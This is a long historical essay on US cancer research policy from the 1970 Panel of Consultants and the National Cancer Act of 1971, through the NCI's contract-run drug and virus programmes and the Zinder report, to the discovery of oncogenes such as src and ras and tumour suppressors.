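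The panel presented its report in December 1970. It recommended a comprehensive national plan and a new agency, the National Cancer Authority, which would take over the National Cancer Institute and be independent of NIH. It also proposed raising the budget from $230 million in fiscal 1971 to $400 million the following year, then by $100 million to $150 million a year until it reached between $800 million and $1 billion in 1976. The report called cancer "an implacable foe" and was generally more cautious than the advertisement.

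The scientific section of the panel's report was a weak foundation for such large requests. The panel's scientists wrote it in a hurry and finished it almost two months after the members had agreed on the main recommendations. It listed 103 areas of promise, including 23 in immunology and 16 in the study of cancer viruses, and repeatedly mentioned gaps in basic knowledge. A list that long showed that cancer research was active but gave planners little help in deciding what to do first. Joseph Burchenal, who edited the section, called it solid but "not a brilliant report".

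### Why Nixon took up the cause

Nixon's advisers had their own reasons to act, since Senator Edward Kennedy, whom the White House saw as a possible opponent in the 1972 election, was about to introduce a bill based on the panel's report. Schmidt and other Republicans on the panel were also lobbying the president directly. In December 1970 the White House asked NIH what it would do with an extra $50 million to $100 million. Marston, the NIH director, recalled that his staff had more or less settled on $20 million for cancer, $20 million for heart disease and $60 million for everything else.

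In his State of the Union message of 22 January 1971, Nixon asked for the full $100 million for cancer alone and cited the efforts that had split the atom and taken men to the Moon. Robin Scheffler, a historian of science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told KFF Health News that Nixon wanted to take the issue away from his potential rivals and did not necessarily have any particular desire to do something about cancer. Nixon spoke of a favourite aunt who had died of the disease at 38. Both parties had now committed themselves to a larger programme, and Congress was arguing about how to run it.

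### The case for acting on what was known

Lasker and her allies believed that people were dying because doctors were not using what they already knew. Farber had complained as early as 1952 that laboratory research was far ahead of treatment, and that promising compounds were not reaching patients because too few teams and facilities existed to test them. There was good evidence of this shortage. Robert Mayer, who worked at the National Cancer Institute as a young doctor, remembered planes bringing in children with leukaemia every Sunday night for their monthly chemotherapy, because only a handful of hospitals could provide such aggressive treatment.

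In testimony to a Senate subcommittee in March 1971, Farber estimated that doctors could cure half of all cancer patients, instead of a third, if everyone received the diagnosis and treatment already available at the best centres. The American Cancer Society expected about 650,000 new cases in 1972, including 118,000 skin cancers that doctors usually cured. Among the other cases, Farber's estimate would have meant almost 90,000 more cures a year without any new discovery.

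His allies also argued that scientists should not simply follow their own interests and wait for something useful to turn up. They cited the coordinated wartime programme that had produced drugs against malaria. James Holland, a cancer specialist on the panel, called it "a myth" that people studying heart disease were more likely to solve cancer than people studying cancer. Anna Rosenberg Hoffman, a former assistant secretary of defence, noted that the government spent 89 cents per person on cancer research and $410 on defence, and said she would have asked for more.

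In response to critics who said that cancer was nothing like a Moon landing, Schmidt told the senators that the panel was comparing the organisation of the two programmes, not the science. He argued that cancer research needed the same independence in management, planning and budgeting that the space agency had enjoyed. This claim was more careful than the advertisement's, and it did not depend on a cure being close.

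### The scientists' reply

Most biomedical scientists shared the view in Marston's memorandum that the main obstacle was ignorance of basic biology. A medical committee advising the government on postwar research had made the same argument in 1945, writing that "discovery cannot be achieved by directive" and that advances against cancer might well come from unrelated fields. The committee knew about the malaria drugs, but it also knew that penicillin had come out of basic research.

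Marston made this argument at the March hearings. Senator Claiborne Pell asked whether the country would have conquered cancer if it had spent as much on the disease over the previous ten years as on reaching the Moon. Marston answered "absolutely no". He argued that even with the best plan available in 1961, "we would have chosen the wrong places to put the money 10 years ago". Virology in particular, he said, had reached a point that nobody could have anticipated.

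Another senator, Thomas Eagleton, asked whether an organisation like the space agency would make sense if scientists did find a comprehensive explanation of cancer. Roger Egeberg, the administration's senior health official, said that he might then view it more favourably, although he still did not see how anyone could separate cancer research from the rest of biology. His answer suggests that the scientists objected partly to the timing, and thought a centrally managed programme might be reasonable once there was a theory to guide it.

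The scientists also had interests to protect. Kennedy pointed out that research accounted for $540 million of the $770 million that medical schools received from the federal government in fiscal 1969. John Cooper, who represented the medical schools, conceded that a separate agency would not threaten their level of funding, but he worried that it would favour contracts for directed research over the kind of work that medical schools did best.

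Both sides had a good case, but they were talking about different problems. Farber's estimate concerned existing treatments, and the government could have paid for more hospitals and trained staff without trying to direct basic research. Marston was talking about discoveries that no one had yet made. The campaign had promised the public a cure, which for most cancers would require new discoveries, so Marston's objection applied to its central promise even if Farber was right about treatment.

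Rettig points out that the opponents never seriously challenged the claim that cancer research was ready for a major expansion, although many scientists privately doubted it. They had little reason to argue against a larger budget. As a result, Congress heard weeks of testimony without closely examining the assumption behind the whole programme.

### The fight over a separate agency

The debate in Congress was mostly about the proposal to take cancer research out of NIH. Schmidt told the senators that the director of the National Cancer Institute worked under six levels of officials, and that this caused delays and left no one clearly responsible. The General Accounting Office, which audits government spending for Congress, supported part of his complaint in March 1971, when it found that the institute was slow to award and fund grants and contracts.

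Opponents replied that cancer researchers depended on the other institutes' work, and that a separate agency would encourage every other group to demand one. Testimony from the American Heart Association's medical director supported the second point. He told the subcommittee that heart disease killed more people than cancer and was even better suited to such an effort, and that his organisation would choose a separate authority if Congress offered one. James Shannon, a former NIH director, feared that "uncritical zealots" and advertising experts would set research priorities.

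The panel was less united than it appeared. When members first discussed a separate agency in September 1970, only five favoured it, and Schmidt spent the following weeks persuading the scientists. He never consulted the leaders of NIH. In March 1971 Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate and the best-known scientist on the panel, withdrew his support for the proposal. Schmidt later disclosed that Lederberg had attended no meetings. The American Cancer Society was the only medical or scientific organisation in the country to endorse a separate agency. Even the American Association for Cancer Research declined, although Holland was its president.

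By late March, the Senate subcommittee looked unlikely to approve the new agency. On 20 April, the advice columnist Ann Landers, a friend of Lasker's, asked her readers to write to their senators in support of Kennedy's bill. Senators received at least 250,000 letters by mid-May, and later estimates put the total near a million. Alan Cranston of California alone received 60,000 in five weeks. Secretaries in the Senate offices put up signs reading "Impeach Ann Landers". Republican senators who opposed the bill began to fear that voters would think they favoured cancer, and they appealed to the White House for help.

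Nixon responded on 11 May with a plan for a cancer programme that would stay inside NIH but have its own budget and report directly to him. Schmidt, the White House and the senators then negotiated a compromise. Kennedy agreed to use the administration's bill, keeping its number and Republican sponsor but replacing most of its text with his own. This let Nixon say he had kept cancer research within NIH and Kennedy say he had created an independent agency. The Senate passed the bill by 79 votes to 1 on 7 July.

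The House of Representatives was less willing to weaken NIH. Paul Rogers, who chaired its health subcommittee, held four weeks of hearings and produced a bill that strengthened the National Cancer Institute instead of creating a new agency. The House passed it 350 to 5 in November. Negotiators from the two chambers settled on a version close to his, and Nixon signed the National Cancer Act on 23 December 1971.

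### What the Act provided

The Act left the National Cancer Institute within NIH but gave it privileges that no other institute had. The president would appoint its director, who could send a budget request straight to the White House without NIH or the health department cutting it first. The National Cancer Institute's *National Cancer Act of 1971* describes this as "unique autonomy" with special budgetary authority. The Act also provided for new cancer centres and for training specialists. Two months earlier, the government had begun converting Fort Detrick in Maryland, formerly the Army's centre for biological warfare, into a cancer research laboratory.

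Congress created the President's Cancer Panel to address the complaint about bureaucracy. The law's *National Cancer Program* section required the panel to meet at least twelve times a year and to tell the president immediately about any delays or blockages. Nixon chose Schmidt as its first chairman, calling him "an effective leader of men" in a statement that The Cancer Letter (2023) reproduces. Lasker joined a separate advisory board.

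Congress also accepted Farber's argument about treatments that were not reaching patients. A House committee had found that the government no longer provided identifiable funds for cancer control, the work of bringing tested methods of prevention, diagnosis and treatment into ordinary medical practice. The committee wrote, in a report quoted by the National Cancer Institute, that neglecting this work while spending heavily on new knowledge would be "ill-advised if not irresponsible". The Act therefore authorised the institute to run control programmes with money it could not divert to other purposes.

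The law did not set a date for a cure, but many people expected one by 1976. In 1974 the President's Cancer Panel, under Schmidt, tried to correct this impression, telling Nixon that the country was still far from being able to put "either a date or a price tag" on the conquest of cancer. A year earlier, the panel had reported that researchers were less worried about the break-up of biomedical research, or about attempts to plan work that could not be planned, because the National Cancer Institute had remained within NIH.

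Congress authorised about $1.6 billion for the programme's first three years. The institute's funds rose quickly, and came close to what the Panel of Consultants had requested in 1970:

| Fiscal year | National Cancer Institute funds | Proposed by the Panel of Consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | $181 million | |
| 1971 | $232 million | |
| 1972 | $378 million | $400 million |
| 1975 | $699 million | $700 million to $850 million |

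The 1975 figure, from that year's report by the President's Cancer Panel, was nearly four times the 1970 figure. Consumer prices rose by almost 40 per cent over the same period, so the real increase was a little under threefold. The programme was still much smaller than the space programme that had inspired it. Nixon told Congress in 1971 that the country had spent more than $30 billion on space research and technology in seven years, or over $4 billion a year. In 1975 the National Cancer Institute received about a sixth of that annual amount.

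## Planning cancer research by contract, 1955–1980

The National Cancer Institute was managing research through contracts well before the Act of 1971 gave it more money. In 1962 it spent $47.6 million on grants and $27.6 million on contracts, and four-fifths of the contract money went to a programme that tested chemicals on mice with cancer. A much smaller programme looked for viruses in human tumours, and from 1964 its managers planned it with a method adapted from missile building. Carl Baker describes this work in *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*. His account is well informed but not neutral, because he helped to devise the planning method and later directed the institute.

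### Testing drugs on mice

The National Cancer Institute (1974) dates its drug programme to April 1955, when it set up the Cancer Chemotherapy National Service Center. Companies and universities supplied chemicals, and contractors tested them on mice with one of a few standard tumours. The most important test used a mouse leukaemia called L1210. A technician injected each mouse with about 100,000 leukaemia cells, then gave the chemical to some of the mice. The untreated mice usually died within about ten days. If the treated mice lived at least 25 per cent longer, the chemical went on to further tests.

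Those tests measured how toxic the chemical was to animals. Doctors then tried it on patients in three phases, first to find a safe dose, then to see which tumours responded, and finally to compare it with existing treatment. Baker and his colleagues called this sequence a "linear array". It suited contracts because the institute could specify every step in advance without knowing why a chemical worked. By 1971 researchers were screening about 15,000 compounds a year, but several of the drugs then in use, including Farber's antifolates, were older than the programme.

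Paclitaxel (Taxol) shows how slowly the method could work. A government botanist collected bark from the Pacific yew in 1962, and chemists working for the institute published the structure of its active ingredient in 1971. The compound did only moderately well against mouse leukaemia. The institute chose it for development in 1977, after it worked well against a mouse melanoma that contractors had recently added to the tests. If the institute had relied on the L1210 leukaemia alone, it might have passed over one of its most valuable finds. In 1979 biologists discovered how paclitaxel stops cells dividing, and in 1992 it became an approved treatment for ovarian cancer.

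Doctors also learned from the mice how to use the drugs they had. Howard Skipper, whose laboratory in Alabama tested compounds for the institute, found that a single surviving leukaemia cell could kill a mouse, and that a given dose killed a constant fraction of the cells rather than a constant number. If a dose kills 99.9 per cent of the cells, a billion become a million after the first dose, a thousand after the second and one after the third. Doctors therefore had to go on treating patients long after the disease seemed to have gone. By 1965 they were giving children with leukaemia four drugs at once, and Baker reports long remissions and "possibly cures".

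Even so, the institute's staff were uneasy. In notes for a 1964 review, nine years after the programme began, they wrote that satisfactory animal tests were "only now beginning to emerge". They also recorded low morale and the loss of key people. The head of the National Institutes of Health still judged the programme sound. It had a clear measure of success, the survival of mice, and its managers could change the test when it poorly predicted how patients would respond.

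### The case for a human cancer virus

Peyton Rous had shown in 1911 that a virus could cause cancer in chickens, but few cancer researchers took an interest in viruses until 1953, when others confirmed Ludwik Gross's report of a leukaemia virus in mice. Researchers soon found more cancer viruses in animals, including one that caused 23 types of tumour. If viruses also caused human cancers, a vaccine might prevent them. Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had both developed polio vaccines, were among the experts invited to discuss the idea at a government meeting in 1958. Congress added $1 million for virus research that year.

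In 1962 the institute's director, Kenneth Endicott, appointed a Human Cancer Virus Task Force and expected it to finish in about three to five years. One question prepared for its first meeting was why the results so far had been "so meager". Frank Horsfall of the Sloan-Kettering Institute, who thought discoveries came from individual effort, warned the other members against suggesting that there was a satisfactory systematic way to discover the unknown. Ray Bryan, the chairman, replied that the task force could at least free scientists from routine work, such as screening samples and looking after animals, and so make a discovery more likely.

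Laboratories needed this kind of help. A contractor tested 102 cell cultures from 16 laboratories and found a quarter of them contaminated, with two-thirds of the laboratories having sent at least one contaminated culture. Researchers had been looking for unknown viruses in material that already contained other microbes. Contracts for clean cells, standard antibodies and healthy animals dealt with a problem that no single laboratory could easily solve.

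By July 1964 Endicott believed that the search was close to success and asked for an extra $10 million. His strongest evidence came from electron microscopes, which had shown particles resembling mouse leukaemia virus in the blood of 8 out of just over 50 children with acute leukaemia, and in none of 86 healthy people. An earlier count, which relied partly on a quicker and less strict staining method, had put the proportion at about a third of 51 patients. Endicott also cited clusters of leukaemia cases in Illinois, Wisconsin and Iowa.

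This evidence was suggestive but weak. A particle can look like a virus without being one, and a real virus may be present in a sick child without having caused the illness. Endicott also cited an experiment in which monkeys developed bone-marrow disease after researchers injected them with human tumour cells, but he added in his memorandum that some uninjected monkeys had similar damage.

Robert Miller, the institute's chief of epidemiology, published a less hopeful assessment that month. Epidemiologists had found no convincing sign that human leukaemia passed from person to person like a viral infection. Congress provided the $10 million, and Baker later conceded that the planners had paid too little attention to Miller's warning.

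### The convergence technique

Endicott told Baker, the planner Louis Carrese and the virologist Frank Rauscher to "plan me a $10 million program". They shut themselves away for three weeks in September 1964 and produced the plan that became the Special Virus Leukemia Program, later the Special Virus Cancer Program.

Baker and Carrese started with the kind of chart that the Navy had used for its Polaris missile. A project manager lists every task, draws arrows from each task to the ones that depend on it, and estimates how long each will take. The longest chain of dependent tasks sets the earliest finishing date, so the manager knows which delays matter most. Baker and Carrese called their version the convergence technique, because many lines of research were supposed to converge on one target. They admitted that they couldn't estimate times and costs as precisely as missile builders. They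 relied on "decision points" instead of firm dates, each with a list of conditions that researchers had to meet before the programme moved on.

The virus programme's network had two parallel streams, one for finding the cause of human leukaemia and preventing it, and the other for producing viruses and vaccines. A simpler chart from the same month listed eight groups of researchers down the side, covering subjects such as epidemiology, production and laboratory safety. Across the top were four phases:

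| Phase | Planned work | What researchers needed first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify an unknown virus and make it multiply in the laboratory | Patients' samples, cell cultures and test animals |
| 2 | Produce large amounts of purified virus, and antibodies that recognise it | A virus that multiplied in the laboratory |
| 3 | Prove that the virus causes human leukaemia, and develop a vaccine or another way to control it | Purified virus and antibodies |
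| 4 | Test the vaccine or other measure in the field | A vaccine or other measure to test |

Phase 1 was the discovery of a virus. Researchers could list ways to look for one, such as examining blood under a microscope or injecting newborn animals, but trying them all did not guarantee success. Phases 2 to 4 all depended on finding a virus. A missile builder whose part failed could usually design another, but if no virus caused human leukaemia, the planners would have nothing to purify and no vaccine to make.

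The planners stated this assumption openly. They took a virus to be "an indispensable element for the induction of at least one kind of human leukemia" and assumed that it stayed in the patient's body. The second assumption mattered as much as the first, because Bryan had told colleagues in 1963 that some animal viruses start a tumour and can no longer be detected in it afterwards. If a human virus behaved like that, researchers could miss it however many leukaemia patients they examined.

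Bryan had also written that if a substantial effort produced nothing after a few years, this would not prove that leukaemia had no virus, but it would call for a reassessment. The first chart did not schedule regular reassessments. The institute added "monitoring points" only later, when planning the drug programme, and managers then had to ask whether the programme's structure was still right.

The institute's advisory council approved the virus plan unanimously after a brief discussion in October 1964, and all the planned projects were under contract by the end of June 1965. Over a third of the $10 million request was for cell cultures, viruses, antibodies and similar supplies. Another $1.5 million was for special rooms to protect staff from dangerous material. Epidemiology, where the evidence was least encouraging, was to share $1 million with related field work.

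The planners' assumption proved correct in one case. In 1980 Robert Gallo's laboratory at the institute reported a virus, now called HTLV-1, that causes a rare leukaemia in adults. His group relied on a test for the enzyme that Temin and Baltimore had discovered in 1970, and on a growth factor, identified in 1976, that kept the right kind of human blood cell alive in the laboratory. Neither was known when the planners drew their chart. Nobody has found a virus that causes the common childhood leukaemias, which had been Endicott's main concern, and there is still no vaccine against HTLV-1.

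### The Zinder report

By the early 1970s many scientists, including some at the institute, were complaining about the virus programme. The National Cancer Advisory Board, which Congress had created in 1971 to advise the institute, asked a committee under the geneticist Norton Zinder to examine the programme. Most of the nine members came from outside it, but Wallace Rowe, a government virologist, had taken part in it since 1963.

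The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* summarised the findings in March 1974. In one year the programme had distributed $42 million through 131 contracts, while the institute's other support for virus research was $7 million, for 100 grants. The average contract was worth about $320,000 and the average grant $70,000. The committee thought a single programme should not give such a large share of the money to so few scientists.

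The Cancer Letter dates all these figures to fiscal 1972, but the institute's reply dates the $42 million to fiscal 1973. The earlier year is more likely because the committee was making a comparison within a single year, its grant figures were from 1972, and the institute itself used 1972 figures to describe what the 131 contracts had produced. If 1972 is correct, the virus programme accounted for a third of the $126 million that the institute spent on contracts.

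The committee's most serious criticism was of the working groups that judged the contracts. It called the programme's procedures "full of conflicts of interest". Most of the groups' members held generous contracts themselves, and new members tended to get them too. Until June 1973, contractors often sat on the committee that reviewed their own work. Renewal had become almost automatic, and the committee partly blamed this for the poor quality of some of the research.

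These conflicts went back to the programme's design. In 1963 the task force voted to set up electron-microscope centres at the institutions of members who wanted them, and two members then proposed centres at their own institutions. Under the 1964 plan, the same working groups planned research, developed proposals and monitored the results. Baker saw this as a strength, because the people who knew most about viruses were running the programme. It also meant that the people best placed to say the search was failing often had contracts to lose.

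Zinder's committee also believed that the programme had lost its direction. Its targets had "become fuzzy since 1964" while its budget kept growing, and it seemed to have become "an end in itself". Yet the committee did not want to cut its funding. It considered the reasons for studying viruses "well founded" and thought viruses probably caused some human cancers. It also wanted the programme to keep supplying standard viruses, cells and animals, but to all qualified scientists instead of favouring those with contracts.

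Its main proposal was to end every existing contract over the next three years and let anyone compete for the money. Most members of the new working groups would come from outside the institute, and most of these outsiders would at first be scientists with no part in the programme. The advisory board adopted the recommendations.

### The institute's reply and the reforms

The institute answered in June 1974, in a statement that the Cancer History Project reproduces. It said that 14 reviewers rated each project by secret ballot and that two or three groups examined every contract. The 131 contracts supported 2,290 people, about 17 each, so the money reached more scientists than the number of contracts suggested. The institute also credited the contracts with 1,183 publications in fiscal 1972, but Baker's total for 1972 is only 604, more than half of them still in press.

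The institute denied that it had expected a quick solution. This denial is hard to reconcile with the task force's limit of three to five years, or with Endicott's statement in 1964 that success on several critical questions was "quite probable". The institute's legal argument was stronger, because Congress had told it to find out whether viruses caused human cancer, and officials could not direct grant-holders towards a set goal.

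But much of the contracted work was open-ended research. The President's Cancer Panel (1973) had already noted that few scientists objected to contracts for large-scale testing or for supplies such as virus stocks. Scientists did object when the institute used contracts for work meant only to expand knowledge, because they believed it judged such work less strictly than grant applications.

The institute accepted part of the criticism. It promised an advisory committee of scientists from outside the programme to give broad direction, and a separate pool of 60 reviewers to judge individual projects. At least eight reviewers had to attend each meeting, and more than half of those attending had to come from outside the National Institutes of Health. The advisory board asked Harold Amos, a Harvard microbiologist, and three other members to monitor the programme for at least another year.

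In October 1976 John Moloney, who ran the virus programme, told the board that his scientists were no longer looking only for a virus particle from which to make a vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *Move Starts to Strip Anticancer Drug Regulation From FDA* (1976). The programme's goals had changed, and they were now studying how viral genes turn normal cells into cancer cells. This work contributed to the discovery of oncogenes. The programme's budget had fallen slightly over three years. Amos now called its reviewers and review process first rate.

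Moloney also claimed some credit for Baltimore's discovery of the enzyme, because the programme had supplied Baltimore with resources. The planned route from virus to vaccine did not prove valuable, but if Moloney was right, one of the programme's most useful contributions was to an experiment whose result its planners had not foreseen.

Schmidt, still chairman of the President's Cancer Panel, asked why the institute did not simply rely on grants. Another board member, Werner Henle, answered that applications for virus research did badly in grant review. Schmidt replied that many scientists felt the field was "not ready". Philippe Shubik, who studied cancer-causing chemicals, recalled a provision that negative findings would end the programme, and said that the findings had been negative. Shubik had a rival field to promote, but he had also sat on the council that approved the plan in 1964.

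Alan Rabson, who ran another of the institute's divisions, defended contracts by citing Louis Pasteur. An industrialist had asked Pasteur to find out what was going wrong in making alcohol from beets, and the French government had asked him to study diseases of wine and silkworms. Rabson argued that the institute could likewise use a contract to pose a question and let scientists choose how to answer it. The board's chairman, Jonathan Rhoads, suggested that Pasteur was perhaps better known for work that had been "grant supported".

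Contracts were also slower than grants. Rauscher, by then the institute's director, said in 1976 that funding a promising new lead took 12 to 14 months through a contract and nine months through a grant.

### The National Cancer Program Plan

While the virus programme was attracting criticism, the institute was extending formal planning to all cancer research, as the Act required. Carrese was now in charge of planning. Between October 1971 and March 1972, 250 scientists and doctors attended 41 planning sessions and two large review meetings. By January 1973 the institute had printed two volumes of the plan and was preparing a third, on management.

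The President's Cancer Panel described the plan as a complete inventory of the areas researchers needed to cover, meant to ensure that nothing "falls between the cracks". This aim was more modest than that of the 1964 virus plan and did not depend on a single discovery. But, like the Panel of Consultants' long list of promising areas, the plan did little to set priorities. In 1973 TIME reported that many doctors opposed the programme's aims because they did not believe a massive, single-minded effort could conquer cancer.

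The institute also submitted the plan to the Institute of Medicine, a branch of the National Academy of Sciences. A committee led by the physician Lewis Thomas concluded that central planning could work very well for some kinds of research but far less well for others, including some needed to solve cancer. The President's Cancer Panel praised this review as one of the year's most thoughtful documents on cancer research. The panel said the cancer institute's director accepted the point and would continue to rely heavily on individual scientists and independent groups for new ideas.

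Many critics were not reassured. The President's Cancer Panel listed their complaints in another report. The critics accused the programme's leaders of thinking that business management could solve the mysteries of biology, and of using contracts at the expense of grants.

### Was basic research paying for the programme?

In the early summer of 1974 two Nobel laureates, Arthur Kornberg of Stanford University and Salvador Luria of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked the programme on national television. The Cancer Letter's *National TV Attack on Cancer Program Gets Response From Schmidt* quotes Kornberg as saying that the government had diverted money from basic research and the training of young scientists to the war on cancer. Spiegelman agreed, warning that cancer research could not flourish "in the midst of a biological desert".

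Schmidt replied with the institute's accounts:

| Fiscal year | Institute's total funds | Research supported by grants | Grants as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | $180 million | $72 million | 40% |
| 1971 | $232 million | $89 million | 38% |
| 1972 | $378 million | $120 million | 32% |
| 1973 | $432 million | $160 million | 37% |
| 1974 | $589 million | $218 million | 37% |

The share of the budget spent on grants fell in 1972, when money for the new programme first arrived, but then mostly recovered. The amount spent on grants tripled in four years, while consumer prices rose by about a quarter. The 1974 total is somewhat inflated because it includes about $60 million from the previous year that the administration had withheld until the courts ordered its release. Even without that money, the institute was spending far more on grants than before the Act.

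Contracts did not displace grants either. In 1972 the institute spent about as much on research through contracts as through grants. By 1974 Schmidt put research contracts at $95 million, less than half the figure for grants. The contract figures for the two years may not cover exactly the same work, but the shift toward grants is too large to fit the claim that contracts were taking over.

Grant spending is an imperfect measure of spending on basic research, because some grants paid for clinical studies and some contracts paid for basic biology. The President's Cancer Panel estimated that about half of the $320 million the institute spent externally in 1972 went to basic research. That half, about $160 million, was nearly as much as the institute's entire 1970 budget, though Kornberg would not have chosen to fund all of the same research.

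The critics had a stronger case about the rest of the National Institutes of Health. Schmidt acknowledged that research budgets had been cut at other institutes that supported basic biology, including those for general medical sciences and infectious diseases. He was not sure that the cancer programme had caused these cuts, but admitted that it was "difficult to prove the contrary". Amos agreed with Kornberg, and thought that a scientist with "a pure idea" had less chance of funding than before 1971. Schmidt had argued from the start that money for cancer should not come at the expense of other research. He now urged the board to help protect the other institutes' budgets and to restore support for training.

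## How cancer genes were found and turned into drugs, 1970 onward

While scientists and officials argued about grants and contracts, a few laboratories studying Rous sarcoma virus, which causes tumours in chickens, were finding the mechanism that cancer research had lacked. In the early 1970s nobody could isolate any of the many thousands of genes in a chicken cell. The virus was easier to study because it has only four genes, and researchers could purify virus particles and make molecular tools to detect those genes, as Fan (2011) explains in *Cell Transformation by RNA Viruses*.

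### Reverse transcriptase

In 1964 Howard Temin proposed that viruses of this kind copy their genes from RNA into DNA, and that the copy becomes part of the infected cell's DNA. His evidence came mainly from drugs that block the making of DNA or RNA. In his Nobel lecture, *Retroviruses and Oncogenes I*, Varmus (1989) recalls that some people thought this evidence feeble. In 1970 Temin and Baltimore each found the enzyme that does the copying inside the virus particles. According to *Discovering, Integrating, and Reinterpreting the Molecular Logic of Life*, heat stopped the activity, as expected for an enzyme. Ribonuclease, which destroys RNA, also stopped it, so the enzyme had to be copying the virus's RNA. Biologists named it reverse transcriptase and called the viruses that use it retroviruses.

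The enzyme was also a valuable tool because researchers could mix it with viral RNA and radioactive building blocks to make radioactive DNA copies of the virus's genes. A single strand of DNA pairs with any strand that has a matching sequence, so the copies worked as a molecular probe. Researchers added them to DNA from a cell and measured how much of the radioactivity ended up in double strands. If a lot did, the cell contained a similar gene.

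### The src experiment

By 1971 geneticists had good evidence that a single gene enabled Rous sarcoma virus to cause cancer. Steve Martin had isolated a mutant virus that stopped making cells cancerous when he raised the temperature and started again when he lowered it. The mutant still multiplied at the higher temperature, so the virus did not need this gene to reproduce. Researchers later named the gene src, short for sarcoma. Peter Vogt then found mutants that multiplied but had permanently lost the ability to cause cancer. Their RNA was about 15 per cent shorter than normal, and the missing piece presumably contained src.

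Harold Varmus and J. Michael Bishop, at the University of California, San Francisco, wanted to know whether healthy cells also contained src. Robert Huebner and George Todaro of the National Cancer Institute had proposed in 1969 that animals inherit dormant virus genes, including cancer genes, from infections of their distant ancestors, and that chemicals or radiation cause cancer by activating these genes. Bishop (1989), in *Retroviruses and Oncogenes II*, says he started the work to test this hypothesis.

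His group needed a probe for src alone, and made one by subtraction. They used reverse transcriptase to copy the RNA of the complete virus into short radioactive strands of DNA, some from src and most from the other genes. They mixed these strands with RNA from Vogt's shortened mutant. Strands from the other genes paired with matching RNA, but the src strands had nothing to pair with. They then passed the mixture through hydroxyapatite, a mineral that separates double strands from single ones, and kept the single strands. Ramareddy Guntaka made the first attempts, and Dominique Stehelin produced a probe that was pure enough. It paired almost completely with RNA from the full virus and not significantly with RNA from the mutant.

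Stehelin found that the src probe also paired with DNA from healthy chickens, but an inherited virus could still explain this. The decisive test used DNA from other birds. The src probe paired well with DNA from quail, ducks and even emus, which are only very distantly related to chickens. A second probe, made from the rest of the virus's genes, paired well with chicken DNA but poorly with DNA from other species. If src had entered the chicken's ancestors as part of a virus, the two probes should have given similar results. Birds had apparently kept src for at least 100 million years, so it was probably doing something useful.

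Stehelin, Varmus, Bishop and Vogt (1976) reported the result in *DNA related to the transforming gene(s) of avian sarcoma viruses*. They concluded that src was a normal cellular gene and that an ancestor of the virus had picked it up from a chicken in slightly altered form. They also suggested that the gene might help control normal growth and that chemicals or radiation might turn it into a cancer gene without a virus. Bishop later called this speculation "pure bravado", because they did not yet know that they had found a complete, working gene.

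Other experiments settled the main doubts over the next five years. Joan Brugge and Ray Erikson identified the viral gene's protein, and researchers then found an almost identical one in normal cells. In chickens, src was on a small chromosome, while the inherited virus genes were on large ones. Noncoding stretches of DNA also interrupt the cellular gene, as they do in most animal genes but not in inherited viruses. Deborah Spector, in the San Francisco group, found src in mammals, including humans.

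The protein's function explained how a single gene could change a cell so much. It is a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate to other proteins. Cells use phosphate to switch proteins on and off, so one overactive kinase can alter many processes at once. The virus makes much more of the protein than a normal cell does, and small differences in structure make the viral version more active. At the Salk Institute in California, Tony Hunter and Bart Sefton found that the kinase attaches phosphate to tyrosine, one of the building blocks of proteins. According to Bishop, they were partly lucky, because a wrongly prepared solution separated two products that normally ran together.

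### Mutations in human tumours

Most human cancers do not involve a retrovirus, so genes like src might have mattered only in animals. Researchers tested this by moving DNA from human tumours into mouse cells. *The molecular understanding of cancer* describes how the groups of Michael Wigler, Robert Weinberg and Mariano Barbacid did this with DNA from a human bladder cancer. Some of the mouse cells became cancerous, but DNA from normal human cells did not have this effect. In 1982 the groups identified the gene responsible as a human form of ras, which virologists already knew from a virus that causes tumours in rodents.

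The cancerous form of the ras gene differed from the normal one by a single letter of DNA, which changed one of the protein's 189 building blocks. The Ras protein is a switch in the chain of signals that makes a cell grow. It is on while it holds a small molecule called GTP, and it normally switches itself off by breaking the GTP down. The altered protein does this very slowly, so the signal continues. Cells often acquire mutations in the laboratory, so this one might have arisen there. In 1984 Barbacid's laboratory at the National Cancer Institute and colleagues in Milan answered this objection by finding a ras mutation in a patient's tumour but not in the patient's normal tissue.

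Cancer can also result from the loss of genes that restrain growth, known as tumour suppressors. In 1971 Alfred Knudson studied retinoblastoma, a childhood eye cancer that sometimes runs in families, and proposed that a cell becomes cancerous only when it loses both copies of a particular gene. If a developing retina has two million cells, and each copy of the gene has a one-in-a-million chance of damage, a child who inherits one damaged copy will lose the other in about two cells on average, and will probably develop tumours, often in both eyes. With the same odds, a child who inherits two good copies has only about two chances in a million of losing both in even one cell. Researchers isolated the gene, RB1, in 1986.

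In 1979 researchers studying SV40, a tumour virus found in monkeys, discovered that one of the virus's proteins binds to a host-cell protein now called p53. Scientists thought p53 caused cancer until 1989, when experiments showed that its normal form suppresses tumours. The p53 gene is the most commonly mutated gene in human cancer.

By the late 1980s researchers knew of at least 60 genes that could turn into oncogenes. In *Cancer Genes*, Vogt (2026) recalls that several came from tumours collected over two days at a Los Angeles plant that processed old laying hens. Doctors could also use one gene, N-myc, to help judge the prognosis of children with neuroblastoma, a cancer of immature nerve cells. Those whose tumours contained many extra copies of the gene generally had a worse prognosis.

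But the same research made a single cure look even less likely. Bishop reported in 1989 that colon and breast cancers each had at least five common kinds of genetic damage and lung cancer at least four. He thought it reasonable to hope for drugs that blocked the proteins made by oncogenes, but said nobody was close to having them. Src itself had still not been convincingly linked to human cancer, although its discovery had led researchers to genes that had been.

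### From the Philadelphia chromosome to imatinib

The first major success with such a drug came in chronic myeloid leukaemia, which usually develops slowly for several years and then becomes rapidly fatal. In Philadelphia in 1960, Peter Nowell and David Hungerford noticed an abnormally small chromosome in patients' leukaemia cells. As *Cancer: From a Genetic Disorder to a Systemic Disease* recounts, Janet Rowley later used a new staining method to show that chromosomes 9 and 22 had exchanged pieces. She published this in 1973, but nobody yet knew which genes the exchange had affected.

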